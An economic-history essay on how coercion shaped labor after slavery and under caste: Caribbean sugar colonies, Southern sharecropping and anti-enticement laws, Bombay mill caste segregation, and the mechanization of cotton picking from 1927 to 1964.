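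Falling demand for sugar helped workers only where it also broke the planters' control of land and courts. In the Virgin Islands, wages nearly tripled relative to Barbados within twenty years. In Jamaica, where the sugar estates shrank drastically, the number of small freehold farms grew from 2,114 in 1838 to 111,957 in 1890, and small farmers and squatters raised their share of the island's exports from 10 to 39 percent between 1850 and 1890. In Barbados, planters kept growing sugar on nearly all the land, and workers bore the full loss from the lower price.

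The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The estimate in the table implies that a complete collapse of sugar raised wages by 55 percent, other things equal, while the 2016 draft puts the gain at about 100 percent. VoxEU reports a 60 percent gain when planters lost only half their power, and attributes about three-quarters of that gain to less coercion. The jail figures cover every kind of offense, although in Grenada about two-thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 involved legal coercion.

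A more serious difficulty is that the hills that weakened the planters also gave workers somewhere else to go, so wages may have risen partly because of the available land rather than gentler courts. The hurricanes help separate these explanations, since a storm that wrecks a sugar mill does not improve a hillside farm. Comparing parishes within the same colony and year also helps, because they would have shared most changes in outside opportunities. Parishes with ten percentage points more of their farmland in sugar had about six more deaths per thousand people, though such figures survive for only three colonies.

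The hierarchy loosened in pay and exposure to force, but it eventually hardened in political power. Jamaica's planter party lost its majority by the middle of the century, and at one point 38 percent of the island's legislators were Black. As small farmers gained votes, the elites of several colonies persuaded their assemblies to abolish themselves and hand power to councils appointed in London.

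### A sharecropper's year

Freed people in the American South also wanted farms of their own, but most did not get them, because the federal government gave nearly all the land it had seized back to its former owners. Freed people resisted working in gangs under an overseer, and planters had little cash for wages. The result was sharecropping, in which a family farmed another person's land for a share of the crop. The landlord usually supplied the land, cabin, mule and tools, and each side took half the cotton. The agreement ran for a year, and they settled accounts after the harvest.

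The family had to eat in the meantime, so it bought food and clothing on credit from the landlord or a merchant. *An American Dilemma*, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States, draws on a survey of 1934 in which this credit lasted seven months on average and came to $88 a year. A 1936 study of the Yazoo-Mississippi Delta, the rich cotton plain in the northwest of Mississippi, put the typical cropper's advances at $94, or $162 with the cropper's part of the farming costs. Suppose such a family raised six bales of 500 pounds and paid a flat 10 percent for credit. Its account then depended on the price of cotton:

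| | Cotton at 10 cents | Cotton at 12 cents | Cotton at 14 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the crop | $300.00 | $360.00 | $420.00 |
| Family's half | $150.00 | $180.00 | $210.00 |
| Advances | −$162.00 | −$162.00 | −$162.00 |
| Interest | −$16.20 | −$16.20 | −$16.20 |
| Balance | −$28.20 | $1.80 | $31.80 |

(The example leaves out the cottonseed, which was worth much less than the lint.)

The 10 percent charge on this credit was high. A family that drew equal amounts over seven months and then repaid everything borrowed each dollar for four months on average, so it paid about 30 percent a year. Few croppers could check the sums. Most had no written contract, and the landlord both sold the cotton and kept the books. In the middle column, a single false entry of two dollars would have put the family in debt.

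In practice, farming families often made no money from a year's work. In 1898, when cotton was cheap, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois collected the results of 271 families in Georgia. Three had gone bankrupt, 162 ended the year in debt, 53 broke even and 53 made a profit.

Sharecropping protected families from some risk. The U.S. Department of Agriculture reported in 1916 that croppers in the Delta earned an average of $333 for the year's labor, compared with $398 for share renters, who usually owned their mules and kept more of the crop, and $478 for tenants who paid a cash rent. But the renters failed more often. Landlords made a steady 6 to 7 percent on land they let for cash, while their return from croppers rose and fell with the harvest. A family with no savings could reasonably prefer the cropper's terms, but that doesn't explain why landlords also needed laws to keep families from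 leaving.

### Liens and laws against leaving

A crop lien was a lender's legal claim on a crop, often made before the crop was planted. According to *An American Dilemma*, a cropper in most cotton states could not sell any cotton until the landlord had recovered the rent and the advances, and in nine of those states the landlord could sell whatever else the tenant owned to cover the debt. A family that ended the year owing money could usually move only if another landlord paid off the account. Landlords also kept workers through paternalism, giving protection and favors in return for loyal, cheap labor.

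Vagrancy laws made it dangerous to be without a landlord. Mississippi's law of 1865 required Black residents to show written proof of a home or job each January, just when the old contracts had ended. The court could fine those without it, and if they did not pay within five days, the sheriff could hire them out to anyone who would pay the fine. Federal authorities struck down these openly racial codes, but Southern legislatures later passed vagrancy laws that did not mention race and left sheriffs to enforce them as they pleased. Other states made it a crime to take an advance and then leave the job. Alabama convicted Alonzo Bailey, a Black farmhand, under such a law after he quit a year's contract that had paid him $15 in advance. The Supreme Court overturned the law in 1911.

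Southern legislatures also fined employers who made offers to other employers' workers, to limit the competition among landowners that Domar had described. Anti-enticement laws punished anyone who recruited a worker already under contract to someone else. Trudeau's *Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration* describes a second group of laws, which dealt with emigrant agents, the recruiters whom railroads, mines and distant planters sent to find Black workers. Georgia charged these agents $500 for each county in which they worked, and the Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1900.

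In *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (2010), the economist Suresh Naidu measures the effects of enticement fines by comparing places and years in which the fines differed. A $13 increase in the fine, or about 10 percent, reduced the chance that a Black sharecropper would move by 12 percent and lowered daily farm wages by one cent. The published summary gives the wage decline as 0.1 percent, but 1 percent is more plausible because farmhands then earned around a dollar a day. The higher fine also reduced what Black workers gained from each additional year of experience by 0.6 percent. After twenty years, that would leave a worker earning about 11 percent less.

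The large effect over a whole working life makes sense if workers got raises mainly by moving to a better landlord. A fine barely changes a worker's starting wage, but it means that fewer landlords make a better offer in each later year. Naidu drew on three sources: the recalled work histories of farmers in Jefferson County, Arkansas, yearly farm wages by state, and the earnings of people who had grown up under different laws. States may have raised their fines because workers were becoming harder to hold, which would confuse cause and effect in the state figures. But such states would normally have had rising wages and more movement, so this bias would probably make the harm look smaller than it was. In related work, Naidu found that laws against changing employers kept more Black than white Southerners in the countryside and in farm work.

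### Voting and moving north

The landlords' control was weaker where Black communities could act together. Chay and Munshi (2011), in *Black Mobilization After Emancipation*, compare Southern places by how much land their planters had put into labor-intensive crops under slavery. Such crops kept many enslaved people living and working close together, while people on grain farms were more scattered. Chay and Munshi find that Black Southerners acted together in politics between 1870 and 1890, and in migrating to Northern cities between 1916 and 1930, but only in places where slavery had left dense communities.

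*Black Networks After Emancipation* (2015), a later version of the study, offers a theory of why the effect has a threshold. A sharecropper who voted against the landlord's candidate alone could lose the farm, and a migrant who went north alone might arrive with no job and no place to stay. Neighbors can share those risks, but only if they know one another well enough to count on help in return. Where ties are too weak, no group forms, so slightly stronger ties make no difference. Above the threshold, participation rises with the strength of the ties.

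This pattern is useful evidence because most rival explanations, such as richer soil or higher wages, would produce a smooth slope rather than a sudden bend. The evidence is weaker for politics than for migration, because a candidate needs more votes than the opponent to win. Election results could therefore bend at the point where Black voters became a majority even if social ties did not matter.

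Evidence on where migrants settled also suggests that networks influenced where people moved. *Migration Networks and Location Decisions* estimates that when one Black migrant moved from a Southern town to a particular county, an average of 1.9 others from the town made the same move. For white migrants leaving the Great Plains, the estimate was 0.4.

Between about 1890 and 1908, Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and similar devices to take the vote from most Black men, which left migration as the main way to refuse planters' terms. During the First World War, Northern factories lost their supply of European immigrants and began hiring Black Southerners. About 1.5 million moved north between 1915 and 1940, after fifty years in which few had gone, according to Moorthy (2025), in *The Defender on the Move*. Part of the obstacle had been a lack of information. Moorthy classified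 the coverage of thousands of Southern newspapers and found little about life and jobs in the North before the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, began to circulate in the South in the mid-1910s. The taxes on recruiters had also kept away many of the people who might have told workers about Northern jobs.

Racial violence in the South fell during these same years, and Black political organizing grew. The coercion model predicts less force when workers have better options elsewhere, but the timing alone cannot show that migration was the cause.

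### Why landlords kept the mule

Cotton farming changed little while Northern farmers were buying reapers and then tractors. In 1987 the economic historian Warren Whatley argued that the yearly labor contract was partly responsible. Picking needed more workers than any other task, and a landlord who could not find pickers in the fall could lose the crop. The safest way to secure them was to keep families on the land all year.

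A plantation might need 40 people to pick its cotton but only 25 to plow, plant and hoe it, and a tractor might cut the spring crew to 15. If all 40 already lived there for a half share of the crop, the landlord would pay for the tractor and save nothing on labor. The landlord could gain only by dismissing families and hiring pickers by the day in the fall, when every other planter in the district would also be looking for them. Picking needed the most workers, and the available machines did other work. The laws against leaving also discouraged mechanization by keeping the families' labor cheap.

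One explanation for the delay that gives less weight to contracts is that Southern farms were too small. A tractor could not pay for itself on the thirty acres or so that one family worked with a mule. This fits the hill country, where many farmers owned small farms. On plantations, though, the plots were small because of the contracts, and a landlord could have combined the plots into large fields by ending the contracts.

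The cotton plant was another obstacle to mechanization. Its bolls open over many weeks, so pickers had to go through each field several times. Until chemical weedkillers arrived, workers also had to thin the young plants and clear the weeds with hoes. This mostly supports Whatley's argument, because it explains why landlords needed so many workers.

The strongest objection to blaming labor contracts for slow mechanization is that no good harvesting machine existed. Inventors had been patenting cotton pickers since 1850, but none worked well enough to sell in large numbers before the 1940s, so a landlord in 1910 or 1920 could not have mechanized the harvest under any contract. The contracts can therefore account for the slow spread of tractors but not for the absence of picking machines, unless cheap labor also discouraged people from developing them, which is hard to test.

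Farmers in western Texas and Oklahoma, who relied more on migrant pickers paid by weight, adopted tractors sooner. But their farms were also larger and flatter, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of contracts from the effects of farm size and terrain. A better test would be a case where Southern plantations suddenly lost their workers while the land, the crop and the machines for sale stayed the same. The Mississippi flood of 1927 came close to this when it drove thousands of Black families out of the Delta.

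## Cotton mills and caste occupations in colonial India, 1850–1947

In India, birth determined much of what planters in the American South arranged through debts, contracts and sheriffs. Caste is a ranking of several thousand groups. Children inherited their parents' caste and married within it. Weavers, barbers, potters and leather workers had their own castes, although people of many castes farmed. The higher castes believed that contact with the lowest polluted them, and kept those castes out of temples and away from shared water. British officials called the people at the bottom "untouchables" or "depressed classes." Many later took the name Dalits, meaning "broken" or "downtrodden" (Mosse 2018, *Caste and development*).

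B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer and economist from the untouchable Mahar caste of western India, became the Dalits' most important political leader. He called caste a system of "graded inequality." Almost every caste ranked above some other, so even very poor people had a position to defend.

### Village service and Marx's prediction

In many villages, artisans and servants worked for the same landholding families for generations and received a customary share of grain at harvest. This exchange is called jajmani, after the *jajman*, or patron. A carpenter mended the ploughs, a barber shaved the men, and leather workers took away dead cattle, kept the hides and supplied shoes. Some landowners also kept ploughmen, called halwahas, in debt bondage, which tractors later helped to end. In western India the village as a whole usually paid its servants. Mahars there held a hereditary office, the *watan*,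 which gave them a little land and grain in return for carrying messages, guarding boundaries and doing whatever else officials demanded.

Payment in grain protected a family when food was expensive, but it also left the family with, in effect, a single employer. In October 1928 Ambedkar testified before the Indian Statutory Commission, a British body reviewing India's constitution. The transcript, *Dr. Ambedkar with the Simon Commission* (1928), records his account of a client who stood outside the courtroom, behind a little window, while Ambedkar defended him. The man feared that if he went in, shopkeepers would refuse to sell him grain, and the villagers would stop his dues as a village servant and keep him out of the village.

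Farming gave untouchables little chance to escape their caste occupations. The government leased out forest plots for cultivation each year, and untouchables in one district organized to ask for a share. Local officials then assigned them a large area that was all rocky and gave the higher castes a smaller area of fertile soil. In the coercion model, the threat of a boycott makes refusal more painful, and the useless land leaves workers with a poor outside option.

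In August 1853 Karl Marx, in *The Future Results of British Rule in India*, predicted that modern industry would "dissolve the hereditary divisions of labor, upon which rest the Indian castes." British mill owners wanted railways in India so that they could get raw cotton more cheaply. But railways need workshops, Marx reasoned, and a country with its own iron and coal would soon apply machinery to other trades. He thought Indians had the necessary skill, since they already ran steam engines at the Calcutta mint and in the Burdwan coalfields. He expected ordinary Indians to benefit only after workers had taken power in Britain or Indians had thrown off British rule.

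Factories remained few even after the railways were built. The Royal Commission on Labour in India, a British inquiry that reported in 1931, estimated that about 1.25 million people worked in factories that ran all year. India had about 350 million people, so fewer than one in 250 worked in such a factory. Modern industry affected most Indians as buyers of its yarn and cloth, or as people who had made yarn and cloth by hand.

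### Hand spinners and handloom weavers

India was a major exporter of cloth in the early eighteenth century, but by the middle of the nineteenth it had lost its whole export market and much of its home market, mainly to Britain, according to *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson 2008). They date the greatest decline to between about 1750 and 1860, so it began decades before British factories could undersell Indian weavers. They attribute the early losses largely to the breakup of the Mughal Empire and to more frequent drought. Poor harvests raised the price of grain, so weavers needed higher wages to eat, and Indian cloth became more expensive abroad. Cheap factory cloth caused most of the later losses.

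The size of the decline depends on whether one counts workers or output. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, estimate India's total output back to 1600 and find that industrial production fell only slightly, in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. This is compatible with the ruin of millions of textile workers. Suppose a district has 100 weavers and each needs the yarn of four spinners. If the weavers switch to machine-made yarn, the 400 spinners lose this work while the district makes as much cloth as before. Hand spinners earned very little, so their disappearance would barely change an estimate of the value of output.

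Most hand spinners were women, and they came from many castes. They spun at home between other tasks, and widows in particular depended on the income. Machine yarn eliminated more work than any other textile invention in India, but it left most of the hereditary division of labor intact because spinning belonged to no single caste. It also widened the pay gap between men and women.

Weaving belonged to particular castes, and mills both helped and hurt these weavers. Mill yarn made their main material cheaper, much as the cotton gin had for the mills of Lancashire, but mill cloth took customers from them. Historians disagree about which effect was stronger. Those who emphasize survival note that handlooms still supplied roughly a quarter of India's cloth in the 1930s, especially saris and other goods with patterns and borders that power looms could not make cheaply. That share is better evidence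 that the occupation lasted than that weavers prospered, since a weaver could keep customers by working longer hours for less pay. Many also came to depend on merchants who supplied yarn on credit.

Where handlooms survived, weaving remained a hereditary trade. *Communities of Skill in the Age of Capitalism* studies the Julahas, Muslim weavers in and around Banaras and other northern towns, who still worked and passed on their skills as communities in the twentieth century. Other Muslim weavers from the same province went to weave in Bombay's mills.

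### The weaving sheds of Bombay

Bombay's first cotton mill opened in the 1850s. Between the world wars the city had 82 mills with some 150,000 workers, according to Alkazi's *The Militarization of Labour Politics in Interwar South Asia* (2025), although the Royal Commission on Labour in India counted about 118,000. Most were Marathas, a large group of farming castes, with smaller numbers of Mahars and Muslim weavers. The commission reported that the workers came mainly from Ratnagiri, a crowded coastal district to the south, and from the dry Deccan plateau inland. Few of the Marathas had any hereditary connection with textiles. Marx's prediction that industry would dissolve hereditary occupations largely held for them, since a farmer's son could become a spinner, a weaver or a mechanic.

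Workers usually got mill jobs through a jobber, a foreman who hired and dismissed the people under him. Jobbers favored relatives, caste fellows and men from their home villages, and newcomers relied on the same kinds of ties for a place to sleep. These ties helped people move to the city, as they did for Black Southerners moving north, but they also led each group to recruit more of its own members. Ambedkar told the Indian Statutory Commission that the mills divided their departments by caste. Muslims and higher-caste Hindus staffed the weaving department, and untouchables could work in the throstle department, where machines spun the yarn.

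This separation affected pay. The table shows men's average daily earnings in Bombay, from the Royal Commission on Labour in India, converted into decimal rupees.

| Job | Rupees a day | Rupees per loom |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver, two looms | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| Weaver, three looms | 2.53 | 0.84 |
| Weaver, four looms | 2.88 | 0.72 |
| Ring spinner | 1.02 | – |
| Doffer (changes full bobbins) | 0.76 | – |

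Even a two-loom weaver earned 80 percent more than a ring spinner. Maratha weavers said they kept Dalits out of weaving because sharing the work would pollute them. Mhaskar, in *Ambedkar's fight wasn't just against caste. Scholars have overlooked his labour activism*, explains that each time a weaver replaced the bobbin of weft, the thread that runs across the cloth, he wet the end with saliva to tie the knot. Mhaskar calls the pollution argument a pretext.

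Ambedkar disagreed about the motive. When a commissioner asked whether better-paid workers feared that untouchables would lower their wages, Ambedkar replied that it was "merely a question of untouchability." He said some mills were considering handing their whole weaving departments to untouchables, which suggests that the objection was to mixing. His testimony deserves weight, but he was arguing that untouchables needed their own representatives in the legislature, and that case was stronger if prejudice rather than pay explained the exclusion. The rule also protected the weavers' wages, whatever they believed. Untouchable spinners had already handled the yarn that the weavers put to their lips, so a general fear of contact cannot explain why the weavers kept untouchables from the looms in particular.

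Mill owners could have saved money by hiring untouchable workers as weavers, but a mill that hired its first untouchable weaver risked losing all its other weavers the next morning. Suppose a mill had offered an untouchable spinner 1.40 rupees a day to mind two looms. He would have earned 38 percent more than he did as a spinner, and once he had learned the work, the mill would have paid him 24 percent less than its other weavers. Competition for profit should have pushed mills to make such offers, but the savings on one man could not cover the loss of all the other weavers.

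In 1928 the mill owners tried to get more work out of each employee, partly by assigning each weaver more looms. By the figures in the table, a mill that moved from two looms per weaver to three would pay 8 percent less per loom and need a third fewer weavers. The weavers who stayed would earn more, and the rest would lose their jobs. The unions answered with a general strike that lasted six months. Spinners faced similar demands, so untouchable workers had their own reasons to strike, but the unions were also asking them to give up months of wages to protect weaving jobs they could not hold.

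Ambedkar told the leaders of the 1928 strike that he would advise untouchables not to join unless the leaders recognized their right to work in every department. ASAP Connect's *My Father*, a portrait of a Dalit mill worker, puts the Dalit share of the textile workforce at 12 percent in 1940. The threat had some force, since a similar share in 1928 would mean that at least 14,000 people might have kept working through the strike. The union leaders added the demand to their list, "most reluctantly" by Ambedkar's account. The owners replied that if the exclusion was an injustice, they were not responsible for it, and Ambedkar thought they were right.

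The bar on Dalits in weaving outlasted the strike and British rule. Mhaskar, in *Caste, Occupations, and (Im)mobility in Modern Indian Industry, 1870-2006*, reconstructs the caste makeup of the mill departments from censuses, official inquiries, mill owners' surveys from 1940 and 1955, and a 2009 survey of 924 former mill workers' households. Higher and middle castes moved between the worst jobs and the best. Dalits remained in low-paid, stigmatized departments, and workers still kept them out of weaving after the 1950 constitution abolished untouchability. The 2009 survey reached only households that could still be found decades later, but the older records show the same pattern.

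Hiring by caste did not exactly follow the village ranking. Julahas had low standing, yet in the early decades mills preferred them for some of the best-paid work because they could already weave. They kept this advantage only while mills needed their skill. Mhaskar finds that new technology, shrinking employment and growing hostility toward Muslims gradually pushed them out. Mills in Ahmedabad, the second-largest cotton center, may have excluded untouchables less strictly. A member of the panel that questioned Ambedkar said that mills there employed untouchables as weavers. Ambedkar had not heard of this and guessed that they worked on looms set aside for them.

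Mill work loosened the caste hierarchy by making it easier for Dalits to leave village service, since villagers who could withhold a servant's grain had no control over wages paid in Bombay. Dalits could also organize in the city, and some had begun to join trade unions alongside higher-caste workers. Their social standing changed much less. Clement Attlee, a member of the Simon Commission and later Britain's prime minister, asked whether untouchables in the mills ceased in any degree to be untouchable, and Ambedkar said no. When Bombay's municipal schools began teaching all castes together to save money and ordered the children to share drinking pots, a prominent Hindu leader presided over a protest meeting.

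### Hides, tanneries and shoes

Stigma worked differently in the leather trade, because higher-caste Hindus did not want the jobs. Ambedkar testified that the Chambhars, the leather workers of western India, were "entirely untouchable." Their northern counterparts were the Chamars. In the 1860s the army set up a harness factory in Kanpur, and private tanneries and boot factories followed. Railways and steamships opened a large export market for hides. From the early twentieth century some Indian tanneries adopted chrome salts, which could tan a hide in days instead of the weeks or months needed with bark.

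Leather factories offered Chamars wages for work that had once brought them grain and a claim on dead cattle. Chamars faced little competition for these jobs from the castes that kept Dalits away from the looms in cotton mills. But opening a tannery took capital, and most owners were Europeans or Muslim merchants. The new market also made the hide of a dead cow worth money, and in some districts landlords began selling contractors the right to collect hides that village leather workers had customarily treated as their own.

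Shoemaking required only a few tools and a room, and in Agra some Jatavs, a branch of the Chamars, came to own workshops and trade on their own account. They used their earnings to found schools and associations. They also petitioned the government to list them separately from other Chamars, because they wanted to escape a name associated with leatherwork.

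## How machines replaced Southern sharecroppers, 1927–1964

In 1946 people still picked almost all American cotton by hand. By the late 1960s machines picked nine-tenths of it, and sharecropping had largely disappeared. Economists disagree about whether the machines drove sharecroppers off the land or replaced people who had already left for better jobs. The answer matters for bargaining power, because workers who leave for factory jobs have a good alternative to sharecropping, while workers displaced by machines may have none. The shift to machines began before anyone sold a working cotton picker, on plantations that lost their workers in the flood of 1927.

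### The flood

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) describes the aftermath. Red Cross camps, which local planters in effect controlled, housed 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded districts in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. In many camps the authorities forced Black refugees to work on the levees or on planters' farms, and guards beat people they caught leaving. A planter who wanted workers back applied to the Red Cross, which issued passes to send them home.

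Many families left for Chicago and other Northern cities. They had less to lose by leaving once the flood had driven them from their homes. The beatings also discredited the planters' promise to protect their workers from white violence, part of the paternalism that had kept families on the land.

Hornbeck and Naidu studied 163 cotton counties in Tennessee and the three flooded states. They compared how flooded counties changed from their pre-flood levels with how dry counties changed in the same state that had started out at similar levels. The Black share of the population had changed in the same way in both groups until 1920, but by 1930 it had fallen 14 percent further in the flooded counties. Total population barely changed, because white newcomers replaced Black families. In records that traced individuals from the 1920 census to the 1930 one, Black residents of flooded counties were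 14 percentage points more likely to have left their county than Black residents of dry ones, while there was no significant difference among white residents.

Landowners in the flooded counties then mechanized. In 1930 these counties had gained no clear lead in farm equipment, but by 1940 the value of their equipment had risen 81 percent more than in unflooded counties, or 46 percent more after adjusting for soil, terrain and distance from the river. Few of these early purchases were tractors. By 1940 the flooded counties had gained only about one extra tractor for every 25 farms, and the largest increases in farm size came after 1945.

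The gap between flooded and other counties kept widening. If planters had only replaced drowned equipment with newer models, the gap would have jumped soon after the flood, then narrowed as other counties replaced their own old machines. Counties along other Southern rivers, which had no such flood, did not change in the same way. Allowing for the large federal farm payments of the 1930s made little difference to the estimates, although local politicians who had learned to get flood relief may also have been better at getting later funds.

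Farmland did not become more valuable after the flood, so landowners probably gained little by switching to machines. This helps explain why they tried so hard to get their workers back. The flood is good evidence that plentiful cheap labor had kept machinery off the plantations, but it can't show how much the yearly labor contract that Whatley blamed also discouraged mechanization.

### Payments for idle land

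Within a few years landlords were dismissing families they had once fought to keep. Cotton fell to 6 cents a pound in 1932. At that price, the sharecropping family in the earlier example, with six bales and the same advances, would have ended the year $88 in debt. The family owned nothing, so the landlord could not have collected the debt.

Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the federal government paid farmers to take land out of cotton to raise its price. *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* (Fligstein, 1983) explains how the program hurt tenants. Croppers had a right to a share of each payment, and landlords were not supposed to reduce the number of their tenants. But the check went to the landlord, and tenants who felt cheated had to complain to a committee of the county farm agent and respected local people, who were usually planters.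 In 1935 some officials at the agency running the program tried to stop landlords from evicting tenants. The agency's head, Chester Davis, threatened to quit unless these officials left, and the secretary of agriculture gave in because President Roosevelt needed the support of cotton-state senators.

Suppose a landlord had ten cropper families on 20 acres each, and the government paid $10 an acre to leave 80 acres idle. If the landlord kept all ten families and gave them their half of the payment, the landlord would get $400 and the families would have less land to farm. By dismissing four families, the landlord could keep the whole $800, stop advancing food to those households, and farm the other 120 acres as before.

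Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, argues that planters had found tractors unattractive because they feared a labor shortage at the fall harvest, and that the payments and the Depression together removed this fear. Thousands of dismissed tenants and unemployed workers now lived nearby and would pick cotton by the day. Each eviction added to the supply of pickers that every planter in the district could hire, which made the next eviction less risky for planters. Landlords replaced mules and share tenants with tractors and wage laborers, a change that observers in the 1920s had expected only after the invention of a mechanical picker.

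Fligstein's evidence from 741 cotton counties fits this account. Between 1930 and 1940, the number of tractors in a county rose on average by almost 130 percent, while the number of Black tenants fell by 33 percent and the number of white tenants by 12 percent. Counties that received larger farm payments cut more cotton land, and those that cut more land lost more tenants. Tractors by themselves had only a small effect on the number of Black tenants and none that Fligstein could detect on the number of white tenants. The weakness of this comparison is that the largest payments went to the counties that grew the most cotton, so the collapse in cotton prices would have hurt those counties anyway.

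*New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013) later tested the same claim and also found that the program displaced Black and white sharecroppers, in violation of its own contracts. According to Matthews's *Rust and Boll*, the study estimated that a 10 percent increase in payments reduced the number of sharecroppers by 1.4 to 1.9 percent. Tenants farmed 82 percent of the cropland in the Mississippi Delta in 1930 and 58 percent in 1940.

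Unlike sharecroppers, day laborers owed no landlord a year's work and could leave at any time, so the hierarchy became less restrictive. But it became harsher in how workers were paid, because they had no share of the crop and no credit for food in the months when planters didn't need them.

### The spindle picker

Inventors had tried to pick cotton with suction tubes, electrically charged belts and machines that stripped the whole plant. The strippers worked on the short plants of Texas but not in the Delta, where bolls opened at different times and any leaf or twig in the lint lowered its price.

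The mechanical picker that succeeded uses spindles, thin rotating rods that reach into the plant and pull the lint from the open bolls. The lint has to cling to the spindle and then come off. John Rust, who had picked cotton as a boy in Texas, wetted the spindles because he remembered that lint damp with morning dew stuck to his fingers. In 1933 the machine he built with his brother Mack picked five bales in a day at a government test farm in Mississippi. A hand picker who gathered 100 pounds a day needed 15 days to pick one bale, so the machine did 75 days of that picker's work.

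Rust was a socialist who wanted to free sharecroppers from picking cotton by hand, but he knew his machine could also ruin them. A Mississippi newspaper suggested sinking it in the river. Rust and his brother offered marketing rights to the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union, founded in Arkansas in 1934 to resist evictions, but the union could not afford them. The brothers considered leasing the picker only to planters who paid a minimum wage, used no child labor and accepted unions, but gave up the idea because planters could buy a rival's machine without such conditions. In 1938 they set up a foundation to spend the profits on retraining displaced sharecroppers, but there were none. The machine was not yet durable, and the company went bankrupt. Other firms later built pickers from Rust's designs.

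Low pay would probably have prevented mechanization in the late 1930s even with a better machine. Mississippi planters then paid about 60 cents for each hundred pounds picked by hand, and analysts at International Harvester, the farm machinery company, estimated that a machine became worthwhile at about $2.50. During the Second World War, young men went into the army and others found factory jobs, which gave pickers their strongest bargaining position in decades. The Mississippi rate climbed from 57 cents in 1940 to $2.80 in 1948, high enough to make it worthwhile to replace pickers with machines.

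International Harvester showed a picker with barbed spindles in 1942, but wartime controls prevented it from building a factory. It began commercial production in April 1948, according to *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003). The paper estimates the full cost of picking by hand and by machine, including the cotton that machines left in the field or spoiled and the housing and transport that growers gave to hand pickers. The table gives these costs in cents per pound of lint at 1960 prices, and the year in which machines first picked a tenth of the cotton in an average state of each region. The years come from *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008).

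| Region | Machine, 1949 | Hand, 1949 | Machine, 1964 | Hand, 1964 | 10% picked by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West (Arizona, California, New Mexico) | 6.9 | 13.1 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 1951 |
| Delta states (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri) | 9.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 1953 |
| Southeast (Alabama, Georgia, the Carolinas, Tennessee) | 11.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 1960 |

Growers in the Southeast waited until machines cost about as much as labor, then mechanized faster than those anywhere else. Growers in the Delta states took longer than the 1949 costs would suggest, partly because hoeing by hand remained the best way to weed until the late 1950s, and planters who needed workers in May had a reason to keep them until the harvest. Some planters also felt obliged to the families who worked for them and let the workforce shrink as people left.

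Heinicke and Grove doubt that Southern racial customs did much to delay the mechanical cotton picker once it was on sale. The Delta states were only two years behind the West in adopting it, despite having a very different social order. The Southeast was seven years behind the Delta states, even though the two regions had similar social orders.

### Pushed or pulled

Sharecroppers and planters gave different accounts of the change. Mae Bertha Carter said of the arrival of mechanical pickers, "That was the time we was told to leave the farm." Planters in the Delta told researchers in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family. Both accounts could be true of the plantations they described, and either way, fewer people would work in the fields.

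The two explanations imply opposite changes in pickers' pay. If pickers leave for better jobs, growers must pay more to keep the rest, but if growers need fewer pickers, pay falls. Between 1949 and 1964 the rate for picking a hundred pounds of cotton fell by 31 percent after inflation, about twice as much as the price of cotton, while wages outside farming rose. Factory jobs could have drawn many people away, but they could not have caused this fall alone, so the drop in growers' demand for pickers must have been the stronger force.

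One objection to this inference is that planters also hired Mexican contract workers, known as braceros. *Somos Amantes Del Trabajo*, a paper on the postwar Delta, puts the Delta's share at nearly a tenth of all braceros in the country. Extra workers would lower pay even if demand did not fall, but they would also have increased the amount of cotton picked by hand, which fell by about 9 percent a year. A second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that cotton yields rose by 81 percent. Pickers could therefore probably gather more in a day, in which case their daily earnings would have fallen by less than 31 percent.

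Economists have therefore tried to measure each cause, with different results. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine picking. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, attributed 60 percent to wages and 40 percent to machines, and argued that Delta planters mechanized after their workers had moved away. Grove and Heinicke studied the years 1949 to 1964 in the 12 states where growers mainly used spindle pickers. They concluded that machines accounted for at least half of the decline and outside wages for at most about a quarter.

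These percentages measure different things because Peterson and Kislev treated two causes as the only ones and divided 100 percent between them, while Grove and Heinicke compared each cause with the whole decline. Grove and Heinicke's four sets of estimates appear below as percentages of the yearly fall in hand-picked cotton. A negative number means that the factor increased hand picking.

| Cause | Yields affect growers and pickers | Yields affect pickers only | Direct estimate | Direct estimate, allowing for shocks in each year |
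|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper machine picking | 47 | 10 | 56 | 65 |
| Lower cotton price | 3 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Higher outside wages | 4 | 26 | −7 | −4 |
| Higher cotton yields | −24 | −27 | −39 | −32 |

The second column follows Peterson and Kislev's method, in which a heavier crop attracts more pickers but does not lead growers to hire more. Outside wages account for 26 percent and machines for 10 percent. If only those two causes are counted, the share for wages rises to 26 out of 36, or almost three-quarters, which is close to Peterson and Kislev's 79 percent.

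The method is doubtful because it leaves yields out of growers' decisions, although growers with more cotton per acre needed more people to pick it. Yields rose as machine costs fell, so this omission hides much of the effect of the machines. When the first column corrects this, machines become the largest cause.

The results also depend on the years studied. Peterson and Kislev began in 1930, when no farmer could buy a picker, so they had to guess the cost of machine picking until 1948 from wheat-harvesting prices. Their period also included the war, when factory jobs did draw workers out of the fields. Holley considered the same two causes but started in 1949, with better figures for machine costs, which is probably why that result lies between the others.

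Grove and Heinicke's estimates have problems. The model behind the first column implies that cheaper machines alone would have cut pickers' pay by 30 percent a year, which is far too much. The last two columns don't use that model, but they implausibly show higher factory wages appearing to increase hand picking. This is likely because the Western states had both high yields and high wages, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A version limited to 13 of the years attributes 14 percent of the decline in hand picking to outside wages. The estimated effect of machines varies much less between versions, so the broad ranking is more reliable than any single figure.

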